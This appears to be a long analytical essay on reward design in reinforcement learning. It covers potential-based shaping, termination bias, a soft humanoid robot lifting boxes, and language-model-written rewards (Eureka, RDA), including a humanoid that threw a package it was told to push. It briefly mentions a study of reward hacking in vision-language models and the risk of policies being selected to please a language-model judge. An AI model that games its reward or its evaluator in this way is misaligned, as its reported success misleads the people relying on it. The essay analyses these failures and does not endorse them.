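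*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can reach either of two endings in a single step from a starting state with a potential of 0. The first ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for the first and 1,000γ for the second, so it does better to choose the second whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

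The remedy is to set the potential to 0 in any state where an episode stops, so that the agent loses at the end all the shaping reward it received in advance. Grześ had earlier suggested making the last shaping reward zero instead, but that only moves the problem back a step, because the potentials of the states just before the two endings may differ in the same way.

Baloo's task has two endings of this kind, a successful lift and a tipped box, so a programmer who forgot this rule could bring the early grasping back. Suppose four parts of the robot are still touching the box when it passes 80° and the episode stops. If the program still scores that last state at 4, the robot keeps the 4 points it gained by touching the box. After the penalty of 2 and a second's discounting, grabbing the box and tipping it over is worth about +1.8 instead of −1.8, so the robot would again do better to knock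 the box over than to leave it alone.

The rule also explains termination bias, in which a penalty for every step can give the agent an incentive to end an episode early. At a discount factor of 0.995, a penalty of 0.01 per step is the same as shaping with a constant potential of 2, because 0.995 × 2 − 2 = −0.01. Such shaping is harmless only if 2 points are also subtracted from the agent's reward whenever an episode ends. Without that subtraction, the agent can avoid up to 2 points of penalties by ending the episode early.

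Grześ also treats the state where a time limit stops an episode as an ending, so its potential should be 0. That is right if the algorithm assigns no value to anything after the time limit. But training that treats a time limit as an interruption, as Baloo's did, usually adds the critic's estimate of later rewards. If the critic was trained on shaped rewards, that estimate already has the potential subtracted. Setting the potential to 0 as well would subtract it twice and penalise the robot for touching the box when time runs out.

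### How the score affects learning

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best, so it can help only by making that policy easier to find. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how it does this for algorithms that learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return after taking a given action in a given state. These algorithms include Q-learning, for which the paper gives the proof, and Sarsa, which was used for the bicycle.

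Take two learners. One starts with estimates Q(s, a) and receives the shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping, but its estimate for every action in state s starts higher by Φ(s). After each step, Q-learning compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state, and it corrects the old estimate by a fraction of the difference. For the learner with shaping, the difference is

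r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

For the other learner it is

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

These are the same quantity. If the two learners have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, so their estimates always differ by Φ(s). That difference is equal for all actions in a state, so it doesn't change how the actions compare. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on that comparison, and under those rules the two learners behave identically.

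In the three-state loop, this means an unshaped learner whose estimates start at 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for both actions at C. If it moves each estimate halfway towards its new value and goes back from C to A on its first lap, the estimate for going back falls from 2 to about 1.2, because A is worth less than that estimate implied. The estimate for stepping to the goal is still 2, so a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate steps to the goal on its next visit to C. If all estimates had started at 0 and there were no shaping, the first lap would not have changed any of them.

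So a potential is a first guess at how good each state is, and a bad guess can mislead the agent for a long time. Wiewiora notes that starting values strongly influence how fast an agent learns to reach a goal. If they are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, but it grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and actions have predictable results. For tasks with a limited number of separate states, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly and leaving out the shaping. With continuous states, as on a robot, shaping may still be the more convenient way to supply the guess.

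PPO, which trained Baloo, has no table of Q-values, so Wiewiora's proof does not cover it directly. But similar algebra applies, because PPO scores each action by the difference between the return and the critic's estimate. Potential-based shaping lowers the return from state s by Φ(s), whatever the agent does next, and an accurate critic's estimate falls by the same amount, so the difference and the average update stay the same. The shaping can therefore speed PPO up or slow it down only while the critic is still inaccurate, or by changing how noisy the updates are. This may partly explain Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mixed results with such shaping in the lava and wall tasks.

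That leaves Baloo at real risk of another stall. The reward for touching the box comes at once, but the penalty comes only when the box falls, so the critic may encourage early grabbing until it has learned about the penalty. After that, the robot may start to avoid the box. If nearly all its early attempts tip the box over, it loses about 1.8 points each time, whereas it loses nothing by keeping away. Minelli and colleagues saw a similar effect when the penalty for knocking over a peg discouraged their arm from approaching it. In the long run, the robot would have no reason to prefer premature grasping, but it might not learn to lift either.

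How much a potential helps depends on how well it estimates the value of each state. Klassen notes that the ideal choice of Φ(s) is the return the best policy would earn from s. The best achievable shaped return is then 0 from every state, and the agent can recognise a good action by its immediate reward. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same advantage in terms of a "reward horizon", the delay between an action and an accurate estimate of its value. Laud's ideal shaping reward is the benefit of being in the new state instead of the old one, which cuts the horizon to a single step. In experiments with a grid world and a simulated two-legged walker, shorter horizons led to faster learning. However, a designer who knew the true value of every state would already have solved the task.

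A rough guess at the potential can still be useful. Ng and colleagues tried one in a square grid where the agent loses 1 point per step and has to reach the opposite corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that an attempted step makes about 0.8 steps of progress, so they used the negative of the remaining distance divided by 0.8 as the potential. They also tried half that value to see what happens when the guess is too small.

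In a harder version of the grid, the agent must collect four flags in a fixed order before going to the goal, which makes the task more like lifting a box. Ng and colleagues used the potential −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by a fifth of t with each flag. They subtracted 0.5 because the agent is, on average, about halfway to its next flag. They also tested a more finely tuned estimate. They report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can reduce learning time substantially, though a small grid is a much easier test than a robot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, later examined the method on a robot.

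For Baloo, the flags could be a lowered torso, an arm on each side of the box, a firm squeeze and a rising box. The robot could no longer collect points at one stage for ever, but the designer would still have to define each stage in terms the simulator can measure. If the second flag were "touching the box", the robot could earn it by leaning one arm on a top corner, as it did under the original reward.

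## A humanoid threw the package it was told to push

Defining the stages of a task and finding ways to measure them is slow work. Some researchers now leave it to a large language model, a program trained on text that can also write code. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared human-written rewards with rewards from two automated methods. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to push a package to a target. With a reward from the older method, Eureka, it learned to throw the package instead.

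### The package and the human-written reward

The task comes from *HumanoidBench* (2024), a collection of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot with two dexterous hands. The package is a cube with 0.8 m sides but weighs only about 2.6 kg, and the target is roughly 2 m away from it. The benchmark has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote one for the robot to walk to the package, stand behind it, put both hands on it and push it smoothly to the target without losing its balance.

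The human-written reward at each step is the sum of:

- −3 × the distance in metres from the package to the target
- −0.1 × the sum of the distances from the two hands to the package
- up to 1 for standing upright with little effort
- the height of the package in metres, up to 1
- 1,000 if the package is within 0.1 m of the target, which ends the episode.

The height term rewards lifting, so the designers probably expected the robot to carry the package. It would be unfair to blame them if the robot failed to follow an instruction to push, since they did not write the reward for that instruction, but they did want the package to arrive.

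Lee and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the humanoid delivered the package under the human-written reward. In their introduction, it reaches the package but does not deliver it. In the caption of their opening figure, rewards from both humans and Eureka succeed at the task, but by kicking or throwing the package. Their results for individual tasks show that the introduction is right. The alignment rate in this table is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well videos of the robot match the instruction.

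| Reward | Success rate | Alignment rate | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal only | 0.00 | 0.04 | Never delivered the package |
| Human-written | 0.00 | 0.04 | Reached the package but never delivered it |
| Eureka | 0.95 | 0.29 | Threw the package to the target |
| Reward Design Agent | 1.00 | 0.67 | Pushed the package to the target |

On its project web page, *RDA* claims that only its method solves package delivery, but Eureka's success rate of 0.95 contradicts this too.

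The human-written reward did not have the same flaw as Baloo's, because the robot could not gain by stopping just short of the target. Lee and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98, so even 2 points per step for ever would be worth only 100, a tenth of the bonus.

The reward may have favoured falling over. In Lee and colleagues' version of the task, the episode also ends if the robot's pelvis drops below half a metre, a condition that *HumanoidBench* does not list for this task. While the package is 2 m from the target, a standing robot loses about 5 points per step, and falling over stops the losses. One of their early policies took about 120 steps to push the package close to the target. Discounted over that many steps, the bonus of 1,000 is worth only 89 at the start of the episode. By a rough estimate, such a delivery has a total return of about −90, and falling over within 25 steps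 has a return of about −100, so the robot would gain almost nothing by delivering the package. This is termination bias again, though Lee and colleagues do not report how these episodes ended.

The learning algorithm probably matters too. The *HumanoidBench* experiments included soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that Lee and colleagues used. SAC's best episodes on the package task had an average return of −3,553, so it probably delivered the package rarely or never. Two other algorithms, which learn to predict the effects of their actions, had best returns just above 1,000. This suggests at least one delivery in their runs, although their average returns were far below zero.

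### How Eureka writes a reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error that a human designer goes through. Their method works in rounds:

1. A language model, GPT-4 in the original experiments, reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes 16 different reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each one.
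3. The program scores each policy with a task metric that a person has supplied, such as the success rate, and keeps the reward with the best score.
4. The program gives the language model a written summary of how the metric and each term of that reward changed during training.
5. The language model uses the summary to write 16 revised versions. It can change a weight, rewrite the formula of a term or add a new term.

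Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and repeated the whole search five times, so each task took up to 400 training runs. The summary in step 4 helps because a success rate alone doesn't show which part of a reward to change. If one term stays flat throughout training, for instance, the model can rescale or replace it. When Ma and colleagues left out the figures for individual terms, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

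Eureka's rewards beat the human-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, even though the training settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards. Eureka did even better when its first round started from a human-written reward, including a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

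### Why a success rate cannot tell throwing from pushing

In Lee and colleagues' task, the robot succeeds and the episode ends when the package is less than 0.1 m horizontally from the target. The package's height and speed don't matter, nor does whether the robot is touching it, so a package in mid-air counts as delivered as soon as it passes over the target.

Eureka received the same instruction to push as the other automated method, but no step in its loop checked whether the robot pushed the package. It keeps the reward with the highest success rate, so a throw that works 95% of the time would beat a careful push that works 80% of the time. The figures for individual reward terms help distinguish the two behaviours only if at least one term differs between them. A term for the package's distance from the target would improve either way.

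Discounting also favours throwing. If a throw took 60 steps and a push took 120, the success bonus, discounted to the start of the episode, would be worth more than three times as much for the throw. The package is light for its size, which presumably makes throwing easier.

Lee and colleagues publish the prompts they gave Eureka but not the reward function it wrote for the package task. In the prompts, they ask for terms scaled between 0 and 1, a weight for each term, and a large one-off bonus for success. Without the function's code, readers can't tell whether a particular term encouraged throwing or the bonus alone was enough to cause it.

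Ma and colleagues had recognised that a task metric may not match what people want. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and wrote comments, which replaced the automatic summary. The researchers then showed 20 people videos of the resulting policy and the one from the ordinary loop. A large majority preferred the policy trained with human comments, although it ran a little more slowly. The Reward Design Agent uses a language model instead of a person to watch the behaviour.

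### What the Reward Design Agent adds

The Reward Design Agent (RDA) uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5. The model first divides the instruction into subtasks, seven for the package, and writes several rewards with terms for each subtask. After training, it uses frames from three episodes per policy and the values of the reward terms to score each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. RDA keeps the reward with the best average score, whereas Eureka keeps the one with the best success rate. The model then rewrites at most one subtask and revises the reward to fix the main failure.

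In an early round, the robot pushed the package by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 noted that hand contact was weak and gave that subtask half marks. It then revised the subtask to require both palms on the back of the package and changed the reward to match. Each hand now gets a score for being close to the middle of the back face. The lower of the two scores multiplies the rewards for moving the package forward and for being near the target, so a robot that leans on the package with its hands elsewhere earns almost nothing from them.

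This condition is much stricter than the one on Baloo's grasp term, which depended only on height. But it still checks only the hands' position, so a robot could hold its hands in place and push with its chest. Lee and colleagues found that the robot was delivering the package reliably within the first two rounds, but its alignment rate started at 0.30 and took several more rounds to reach 0.68.

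GPT-5 also made mistakes that human designers make. One of its first rewards for the package task gives 8 points for success and smaller amounts at every step for posture, hand position and progress. A robot standing behind the package with its hands on it, just short of the target, would earn roughly 0.7 per step. If it stayed there, it would collect about 35 points, more than four times the success bonus. Another term compares the height of the pelvis with 1.65 m, the height *HumanoidBench* uses for a standing robot's head, so the robot can earn almost nothing from it.

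Watching the robot can expose such problems. In one early episode, the robot leaned on a nearly motionless package close to the target for almost 200 steps, until time ran out, and GPT-5 noted that it had never registered a success. In another task, a robot arm held a charger in front of a socket and did not push it in. GPT-5 concluded that the reward levelled off near the socket and offered too little extra reward for going further. Its revised reward included a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre. As with Baloo, the reward had stayed high without producing success, but here GPT-5, which designed the reward, had a description of what the robot was doing.

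Lee and colleagues tested the parts of RDA on the charger and package tasks together. Adding video analysis to Eureka and starting each round from the previous round's best policy raised the alignment rate from 0.31 to 0.82 and the success rate from 0.50 to 0.83. Adding subtasks did almost nothing for alignment but apparently raised the success rate to 1.00. That last gain is doubtful because, in the main results, the complete system's success rates on these two tasks are 0.67 and 1.00, which average about 0.83, the same as without subtasks.

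### Results on 16 tasks

Lee and colleagues used 12 tabletop robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid tasks. They trained on three random seeds per task and gave both automated methods the same language model, instructions and amount of computing.

| Measure | RDA | Eureka | Human-written | Success signal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop, alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
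| Tabletop, success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Humanoid, alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Humanoid, success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

RDA's small lead in tabletop success comes entirely from plugging in the charger, where it succeeded 67% of the time and every other method failed. Over the other 11 tabletop tasks, Eureka averaged 95% and RDA 92%.

RDA had lower success than Eureka on five of the 16 tasks, higher success on four, and equal success on seven. It did worse at stacking cubes (0.67 against 1.00), inserting a peg from the side (0.67 against 0.99) and, by a tiny margin, rolling a ball. Among the humanoid tasks, it did worse at pushing a box across a table (0.67 against 0.80) and at basketball (0.00 against 0.33). Neither method opened the door in the remaining humanoid task.

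With three seeds, a success rate of 0.67 may mean only that one run failed, so most of these differences are weak evidence in either direction. The method could also be lowering success, because RDA selects rewards by how the behaviour looks and may reject one that works more often but less neatly. For basketball, Lee and colleagues give a different reason, which is that the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from exploring throws. Neither the subtasks nor the videos resolved this conflict between reward terms.

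### A language model as the judge

The main evidence for RDA is its alignment rate, which is based on ratings by a language model, GPT-4.1. It rated how well the robot followed the instruction, from 1 to 5, using frames from each video. No human rated the videos. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one that wrote the rewards. But RDA, unlike Eureka, had spent five rounds selecting behaviour that looked right to a vision-language model, so some of its advantage may come from selecting for what such models rate highly.

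The judge was clearly wrong about the basketball task. It gave RDA's policies an alignment rate of 1.00, although they never scored a basket. Its instructions require the robot to achieve the goal for even a rating of 4 out of 5. If the rate for this task were 0, RDA's average on the humanoid tasks would fall from 0.70 to 0.45, just below Eureka's 0.47.

Lee and colleagues are also unclear about how they calculated the ratings. They say they divided the average rating by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible result, but several of their results are close to 0. They describe 60 ratings per task, but every value they report is, after rounding, a multiple of 1/24, which would fit six ratings much better. If there were only six, changing one by a single point would move the result by 0.04.

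*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that unreliable visual checks during training can do active harm, though it studied this in language models that answer questions about images, not in robots. Its measurements also relied on a vision-language model and may share that model's biases.

The alignment ratings, 0.67 for the push and 0.29 for the throw, fit Lee and colleagues' own descriptions of the two behaviours, so the judge probably ranked them correctly. A small study like Ma and colleagues', in which 20 people compared videos, would be much better evidence of how large the difference is.

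### How people write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people design rewards. In their survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then watched 30 people from four US research universities design rewards this way. All 30 had used or studied reinforcement learning. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates.

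Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and thirst returned at random. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They received $40, and the ten whose agents did best earned another $10.

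All the available algorithms could learn this task from a sparse reward for not being hungry, but 97% of the participants added shaping. In 53% of cases, the final reward failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid its best policy did worse than the best policy under the sparse reward. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

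One participant gave the agent 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. Under these rewards, the agent's best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. The participant had ranked the four states by how good they seemed, and 83% of the group did this at some point. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Baloo's contact reward has the same problem.

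Booth and colleagues also tested whether people had fitted their rewards to one algorithm. They retrained agents on each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. They called the final choice overfit if a reward the participant had tried and abandoned did much better with at least one of them. This was true of 15 of the 22 participants they could assess, or 68%. One person's abandoned reward scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms, and its replacement scored 1,031. The test is fairly easy to fail because one algorithm out of three is enough, but a separate experiment supports this result. In it, they ranked 5,196 rewards for this task by how well agents learned from them. Changing only the discount factor or the learning rate produced an almost unrelated ranking, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

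The study covers one simple task and an hour's work, so the percentages may not apply to a team that spends months on a robot. But the participants had to choose only four numbers, and more than half still got them wrong.

The results on overfitting also matter for the package comparison. Lee and colleagues took a human-written reward from another project and trained on it with their own algorithm, discount factor and rule for ending episodes. RDA and Eureka each generated 40 rewards for that setup and kept the best. A human designer with 40 attempts might have raised the success rate well above zero. The comparison shows that automated search beats an unadjusted human reward, but it doesn't show that language models are better reward designers than humans.

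Automated reward design still requires computation and human work. A complete RDA search takes 240 to 360 GPU hours for one humanoid task and 20 to 40 for a tabletop task. Somebody also has to write the success test and an instruction that describes the right way to move. For the package, that instruction specified the order of the movements, the position of the hands and the smoothness of the push. It put into words much of what a designer would have put into reward terms. Words are easier to write, but they leave the language model to choose the measurements and weights.

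Later studies have focused on making the search more efficient. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports better rewards than earlier automated methods, with a more efficient search, over 35 tasks. *RF-Agent* (Gao, 2026) organises the search as a tree so that the language model can make more use of earlier attempts, and reports strong results on 17 control tasks. A better search still optimises whatever score it is given. If that score is a success rate that counts a thrown package as a delivery, the search may only find a reward that makes the robot throw more reliably.

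## The same soft torso guided by a simple motion

Eureka and RDA both searched for better reward terms. Johnson and colleagues instead dropped the terms for approach, contact and height, and rewarded the robot Baloo for copying a simple motion. Baloo learned to lift boxes reliably, but the motion could already lift most boxes without learning, so the result is weaker evidence about reward design than it first appears.

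### A reward for copying commands

At every step, the robot receives the task reward (10 for a lift, −2 for a tipped box) plus a guided reward of

0.1 × exp(−0.5‖ã − ã*‖²).

Here ã is the list of 13 commands from the policy, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and ã* is the list that the example motion would give at the same moment. The expression ‖ã − ã*‖² is the sum of the 13 squared differences. A perfect match earns 0.1. The robot earns 94% of that if every command is off by 0.1, about half if every command is off by 0.33, and almost nothing if every command is off by 1.

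Because the formula compares commands, the robot receives the reward for each command immediately. In Laud's terms, the reward horizon is a single step. PPO therefore doesn't have to identify which of several hundred earlier commands made the box fall.

This is close to behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce an expert's actions. But Baloo also receives the task reward, so its policy can depart from the example where that produces more lifts. The example therefore doesn't have to be perfect, or even successful. Johnson and colleagues sketched a motion because it is hard to record a person demonstrating one. Soft arms bend along their whole length, so there is no obvious way to translate a human arm's movements into theirs.

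### How the motion makes the robot wait

The motion uses two arm poses, one for approaching the box and one for grasping it. Johnson and colleagues found both in a few minutes by trying out pressures in the simulator. A short program links them:

1. The lift starts moving to 0.9 m below its highest position, and over 2.5 seconds the arms move into the approach pose.
2. The arms hold that pose until the lift has arrived.
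3. Over another 2.5 seconds, the arms close into the grasp pose.
4. The lift returns to the top with the arms closed.

The program uses the lift's actual height to choose which example commands to compare with the policy's. If the policy closes the arms while the torso is still coming down, the example commands still keep them open, so the robot immediately loses reward. If closing the arms changed six of the commands by 1 each, closing them early would cut the guided reward by 95%. Under the shaped reward, closing the arms early could immediately raise the reward.

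The motion also sets a stricter height condition. Johnson, Clawson and Killpack give the chest's normal height as 1.5 m, so it is about 0.6 m above the floor when the arms begin to close. With the tallest box, whose centre is 0.625 m up, the shaped reward for contact began when the chest was still 0.975 m up, nearly 40 cm higher than in the motion. The two conditions agree for the shortest box, so the shaped reward was most permissive with the tall boxes, which tip most easily.

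The motion uses the same poses and height for every box, and relies on the soft arms to wrap round whichever box is between them.

### Results in simulation and on the robot

Averaged over ten seeds, the success rate levelled off near 1.0 within 15 million training steps. That is about nine days of robot time, or less than half an hour in the simulator. Episodes became shorter, as they had with the shaped reward, but this time because the robot lifted boxes sooner.

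Johnson and colleagues then tested a trained policy on 1,000 new simulated boxes. It lifted 94.1% of them, let 3.4% slip and tipped 2.5% over. It took longer to lift heavier boxes but failed only slightly more often with them. Taller boxes were a little easier to lift, probably because a safety limit stops the torso from going low enough to crush the arms against the floor. In the example motion, the chest stops higher than the top of the shortest box.

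Without further training, the same policy lifted a cardboard box in 22 of 25 attempts on the real robot. It made five attempts with each of five boxes, the heaviest of which weighed 9.8 kg. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%.

All three failures were slips with the narrowest box, which was 20 cm wide and deep and 1.1 m tall. A link in the left arm jammed against a protective cover on the right arm. The team had added the cover after training, so the simulator didn't include it. No box tipped over, but the real boxes had weights at the bottom, which made them harder to tip than the uniform boxes in the simulator.

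### The motion works without learning

Johnson and colleagues also replayed the example motion by itself on the 1,000 simulated boxes. It lifted 931 of them, only 10 fewer than the learned policy. They repeated the comparison while pushing down on each box with a force of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kg, for one second out of every two.

| Test on 1,000 boxes | Lifts | Slips | Tips |
|---|---|---|---|
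| Motion replayed, no pushes | 931 | 50 | 19 |
| Learned policy, no pushes | 941 | 34 | 25 |
| Motion replayed, with pushes | 822 | 112 | 66 |
| Learned policy, with pushes | 850 | 50 | 100 |

Without pushes, the learned policy lifted 19 boxes that the motion had failed to lift, and failed on 9 that the motion had lifted. Johnson and colleagues report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014), but their test covers the whole pattern of lifts, slips and tips. A standard test of lifts against failures, using those 28 boxes, gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the small gain in lifts could be due to chance.

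This changes what the comparison with the shaped reward means. PPO had to discover how to lift a box under the shaped reward, but under the guided reward it mostly had to copy the designers' method, which already worked 93% of the time.

Simple motions can do surprisingly well in other tasks too. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk, hop and swim by moving each joint in a repeating wave. The controllers were open-loop, meaning they used no sensor readings. A search algorithm tuned about a dozen numbers per robot, using only the total reward from each episode. Over five tasks and ten seeds, the waves did about as well as PPO, which used 800 times as many parameters.

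SAC did better than the waves on most of the simulated tasks. But when Raffin and colleagues moved the controllers from simulation to a real four-legged robot with springy joints, SAC's speed fell from 0.81 to 0.04 m/s, while the waves' fell only from 0.55 to 0.36 m/s. They deliberately left out the usual techniques for helping a policy cope with real hardware, so SAC might have worked on the robot with them. The result still shows why a learned policy needs to be compared with a simple motion on the real machine.

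That comparison is missing for Baloo because Johnson and colleagues replayed the motion only in simulation. The nearest hardware evidence is the earlier fixed routine, which lifted the object off the floor in all 30 trials, although Johnson, Clawson and Killpack had placed it within the arms' reach. Replaying the new motion on the five cardboard boxes would have shown whether learning helped on the real robot.

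Another useful comparison would be to tune the motion directly. The motion has only 26 parameters (24 pressure settings, a height and a duration), while the policy network has more than 300,000. A search like the one Raffin and colleagues used could adjust those 26 to increase the success rate. The search would need no dense reward, since most attempts already succeed.

### What learning added

The benefit of learning is clearer when the box is pushed. In these tests, the learned policy lifted 35 boxes that the motion had failed to lift and failed to lift only 7 that the motion had lifted, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Slips fell by more than half, from 112 to 50. But tips rose from 66 to 100, and 48 of the boxes that slipped with the motion tipped over with the learned policy.

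To find out why, Johnson and colleagues compared the policy's commands with and without the pushes over the 5 seconds after the first push. They expressed the change as a percentage of the largest possible action, in which all 13 commands are at their limits. The change averaged 0.29% in trials where both the motion and the policy lifted the box. In trials where a slip became a tip, it averaged 1.02% and peaked at 33%. They conclude that the policy often overcorrects when a box starts to slip, and so tips it over.

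That may be right, but the fall could instead have caused the large changes in the policy's commands. A box that is already falling greatly changes the policy's observations, so the commands would change greatly too, even if they had not contributed to the fall. Limiting the size of the corrections and counting the tips again would help settle the question. The policy's training did not include such pushes, and Johnson and colleagues suggest adding them in future.

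The learned policy can also try again after a failed lift, whereas the motion never reopens the arms once it has reached its lifting stage. In one hardware demonstration, Johnson and colleagues knocked a box out of the robot's grasp and pushed it further away. The robot opened its arms, approached the box and lifted it again. With the narrow box that caused the jams, the robot repeatedly let go and tried again until the box landed in a better position.

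The guided reward probably didn't teach this directly. After a slip in training, the example commands would still be to keep the arms closed and the lift up, so reopening the arms would lose guided reward. A more likely explanation is that the policy chooses its commands from what it currently observes. A box back on the floor looks like the start of an episode, when the right response is to open the arms and approach. The task bonus may also have rewarded some second attempts.

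Regrasping isn't always successful. In the simulated test without pushes, 34 boxes still ended as slips, although each episode allowed up to a minute.

### The robot could still earn more by stalling

The guided reward discourages premature grasping, but it shares another flaw with the shaped reward. The robot receives the guided reward at every step, and a successful lift ends the episode. Johnson and colleagues do not calculate how this affects the return, but their numbers are enough to estimate it.

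Suppose the robot has grasped a box and raised it to just below half a metre, the height that counts as success. The example motion now commands the lift to go to the top of its range, which is scaled to 1. To stay where it is, the robot has to command a height about 0.4 m lower, or about 0.47 on the same scale. If the arm commands match the example exactly, the squared difference is 0.53², or about 0.28. The guided reward is then 0.1 × exp(−0.14), or about 0.087 per step. With a discount factor of 0.995, holding the box there indefinitely is worth about 17, compared with 10 for raising it to the success height.

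The table applies the same calculation to other ways of not finishing. It assumes that the box rises with the torso, that the arm commands match the example and that the policy adds no randomness. The hovering row also assumes that 10 cm is too far away for the program to count the lift as having arrived.

| Behaviour from this point on | Guided reward per step | Approximate return |
|---|---|---|
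| Finish the lift at once | none | 10 |
| Hold the box without lifting it | 0.049 | 9.7 |
| Hold the box just below the success height | 0.087 | 17 |
| Hover 10 cm above the grasping height with open arms | 0.099 | 19.8 |
| Let the box slip, then keep following the motion | 0.100 | 20 |

So the guided reward also has a misplaced optimum. A robot that copied the motion perfectly but let the box slip would receive more reward than one that lifted it. A robot could also keep its arms open and never grasp the box.

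Yet the trained policies lifted boxes. One likely reason is that PPO adds random noise to the commands to explore. At the start of training, this noise had a standard deviation of 1 for each command, equal to the distance from the middle of the range to its end. If the example commands are near the middle of their range and the software cuts off commands outside it, even a policy aiming exactly at the example would earn only about 5% of the guided reward with this much noise. Collecting that indefinitely would be worth about 1 point, far less than the bonus.

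Stalling becomes more rewarding as the policy becomes less random. Delaying the bonus by one step reduces its value by 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 points, so the robot gains by waiting once the guided reward exceeds 0.05 per step, half its maximum. This happens when the standard deviation falls to about 0.33, again for a policy that aims exactly at the example. By then the robot had probably learned to lift. The policy may also have strayed far enough from the example to keep its guided reward below that level, but Johnson and colleagues do not report how closely it followed the motion.

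Neither reward makes finishing the lift the best policy, so the guided reward's success must owe much to where it leads exploration. It draws the policy towards a sequence that usually ends in a lift, so the robot lifts the box successfully early in training and starts to receive the bonus regularly. The contact reward did not do this, because it drew the policy towards early grasps that often ended with the box on its side.

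Setting the bonus for finishing the lift to 25 is a small change that would remove the incentive to stall. The guided reward can never be worth more than 20 from any point on, so the robot would always do better to finish a lift that was within reach. Under the contact reward, the bonus would have to grow with the number of contacts the simulator might count. The designer could also gradually reduce the guided reward to zero during training, leaving only the task reward at the end.

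### Was the comparison fair?

The guided reward clearly beat this shaped reward. Johnson and colleagues conclude that shaped rewards alone fail at this task, but testing one shaped reward isn't enough to show that, especially when it differed from the guided reward in several ways.

The designers put more knowledge into the guided reward than into the shaped one. The guided reward specifies when to grasp, how to hold both arms and how far to lower the torso, while the shaped reward has only its loose condition on height. A fairer comparison would use a shaped reward that rewards contact only when the torso and both arms are in position. That would better test whether an example motion is a more effective way to express the same knowledge.

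The rewards also differed in size. The guided reward can add at most 20 to the return, while holding four contacts indefinitely adds 80 under the shaped reward. Some of the shaped reward's problems may have arisen because its dense terms outweighed the bonus, which a designer could fix by making those terms smaller.

It is also unclear how much work each reward took. Johnson's project page, *Reinforcement Learning for Whole Body Manipulation*, mentions experiments with different reward functions and with an expert trajectory, but doesn't give the number of attempts or hours. The few minutes spent on the two poses don't include the time spent coming up with the idea, choosing the formula and setting its weight.

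Another experiment could separate the effect of the guided reward from the effect of a good starting point. A designer could first train the network to copy the motion, then continue with PPO and the sparse task reward alone. The motion lifts 93% of the boxes, so a good copy should earn the bonus often, provided the initial randomness is small. If this worked as well as the guided reward, the motion would matter mainly as a starting point. This approach would also remove the guided reward that the robot could collect by stalling.

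### A potential-based version

The theorem of Ng and colleagues offers another way to use an example. The designer scores how close the robot is to the example and gives reward only for changes in that score, so the robot can't keep earning points by staying close.

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, did this for two simpler tasks. Their score is high when the agent takes an action that the demonstrator took in a similar state, and falls towards 0 as the states become less alike. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, the agent learned much faster with a 128-step demonstration than with the task reward alone. In a version of *Super Mario*, a single run by a poor player also helped.

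Johnson and colleagues cite this work for the idea that a demonstration need not be optimal. But they reward closeness itself at every step, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not apply.

Using the method of Brys and colleagues on Baloo unchanged would be risky. Their score depends on the action as well as the state, so the shaping lowers the return that follows each action by that action's score. A learner has to add the score back when it compares actions, which is easy with a table of Q-values. PPO has no such table, and without a correction it would tend to avoid the demonstrated actions.

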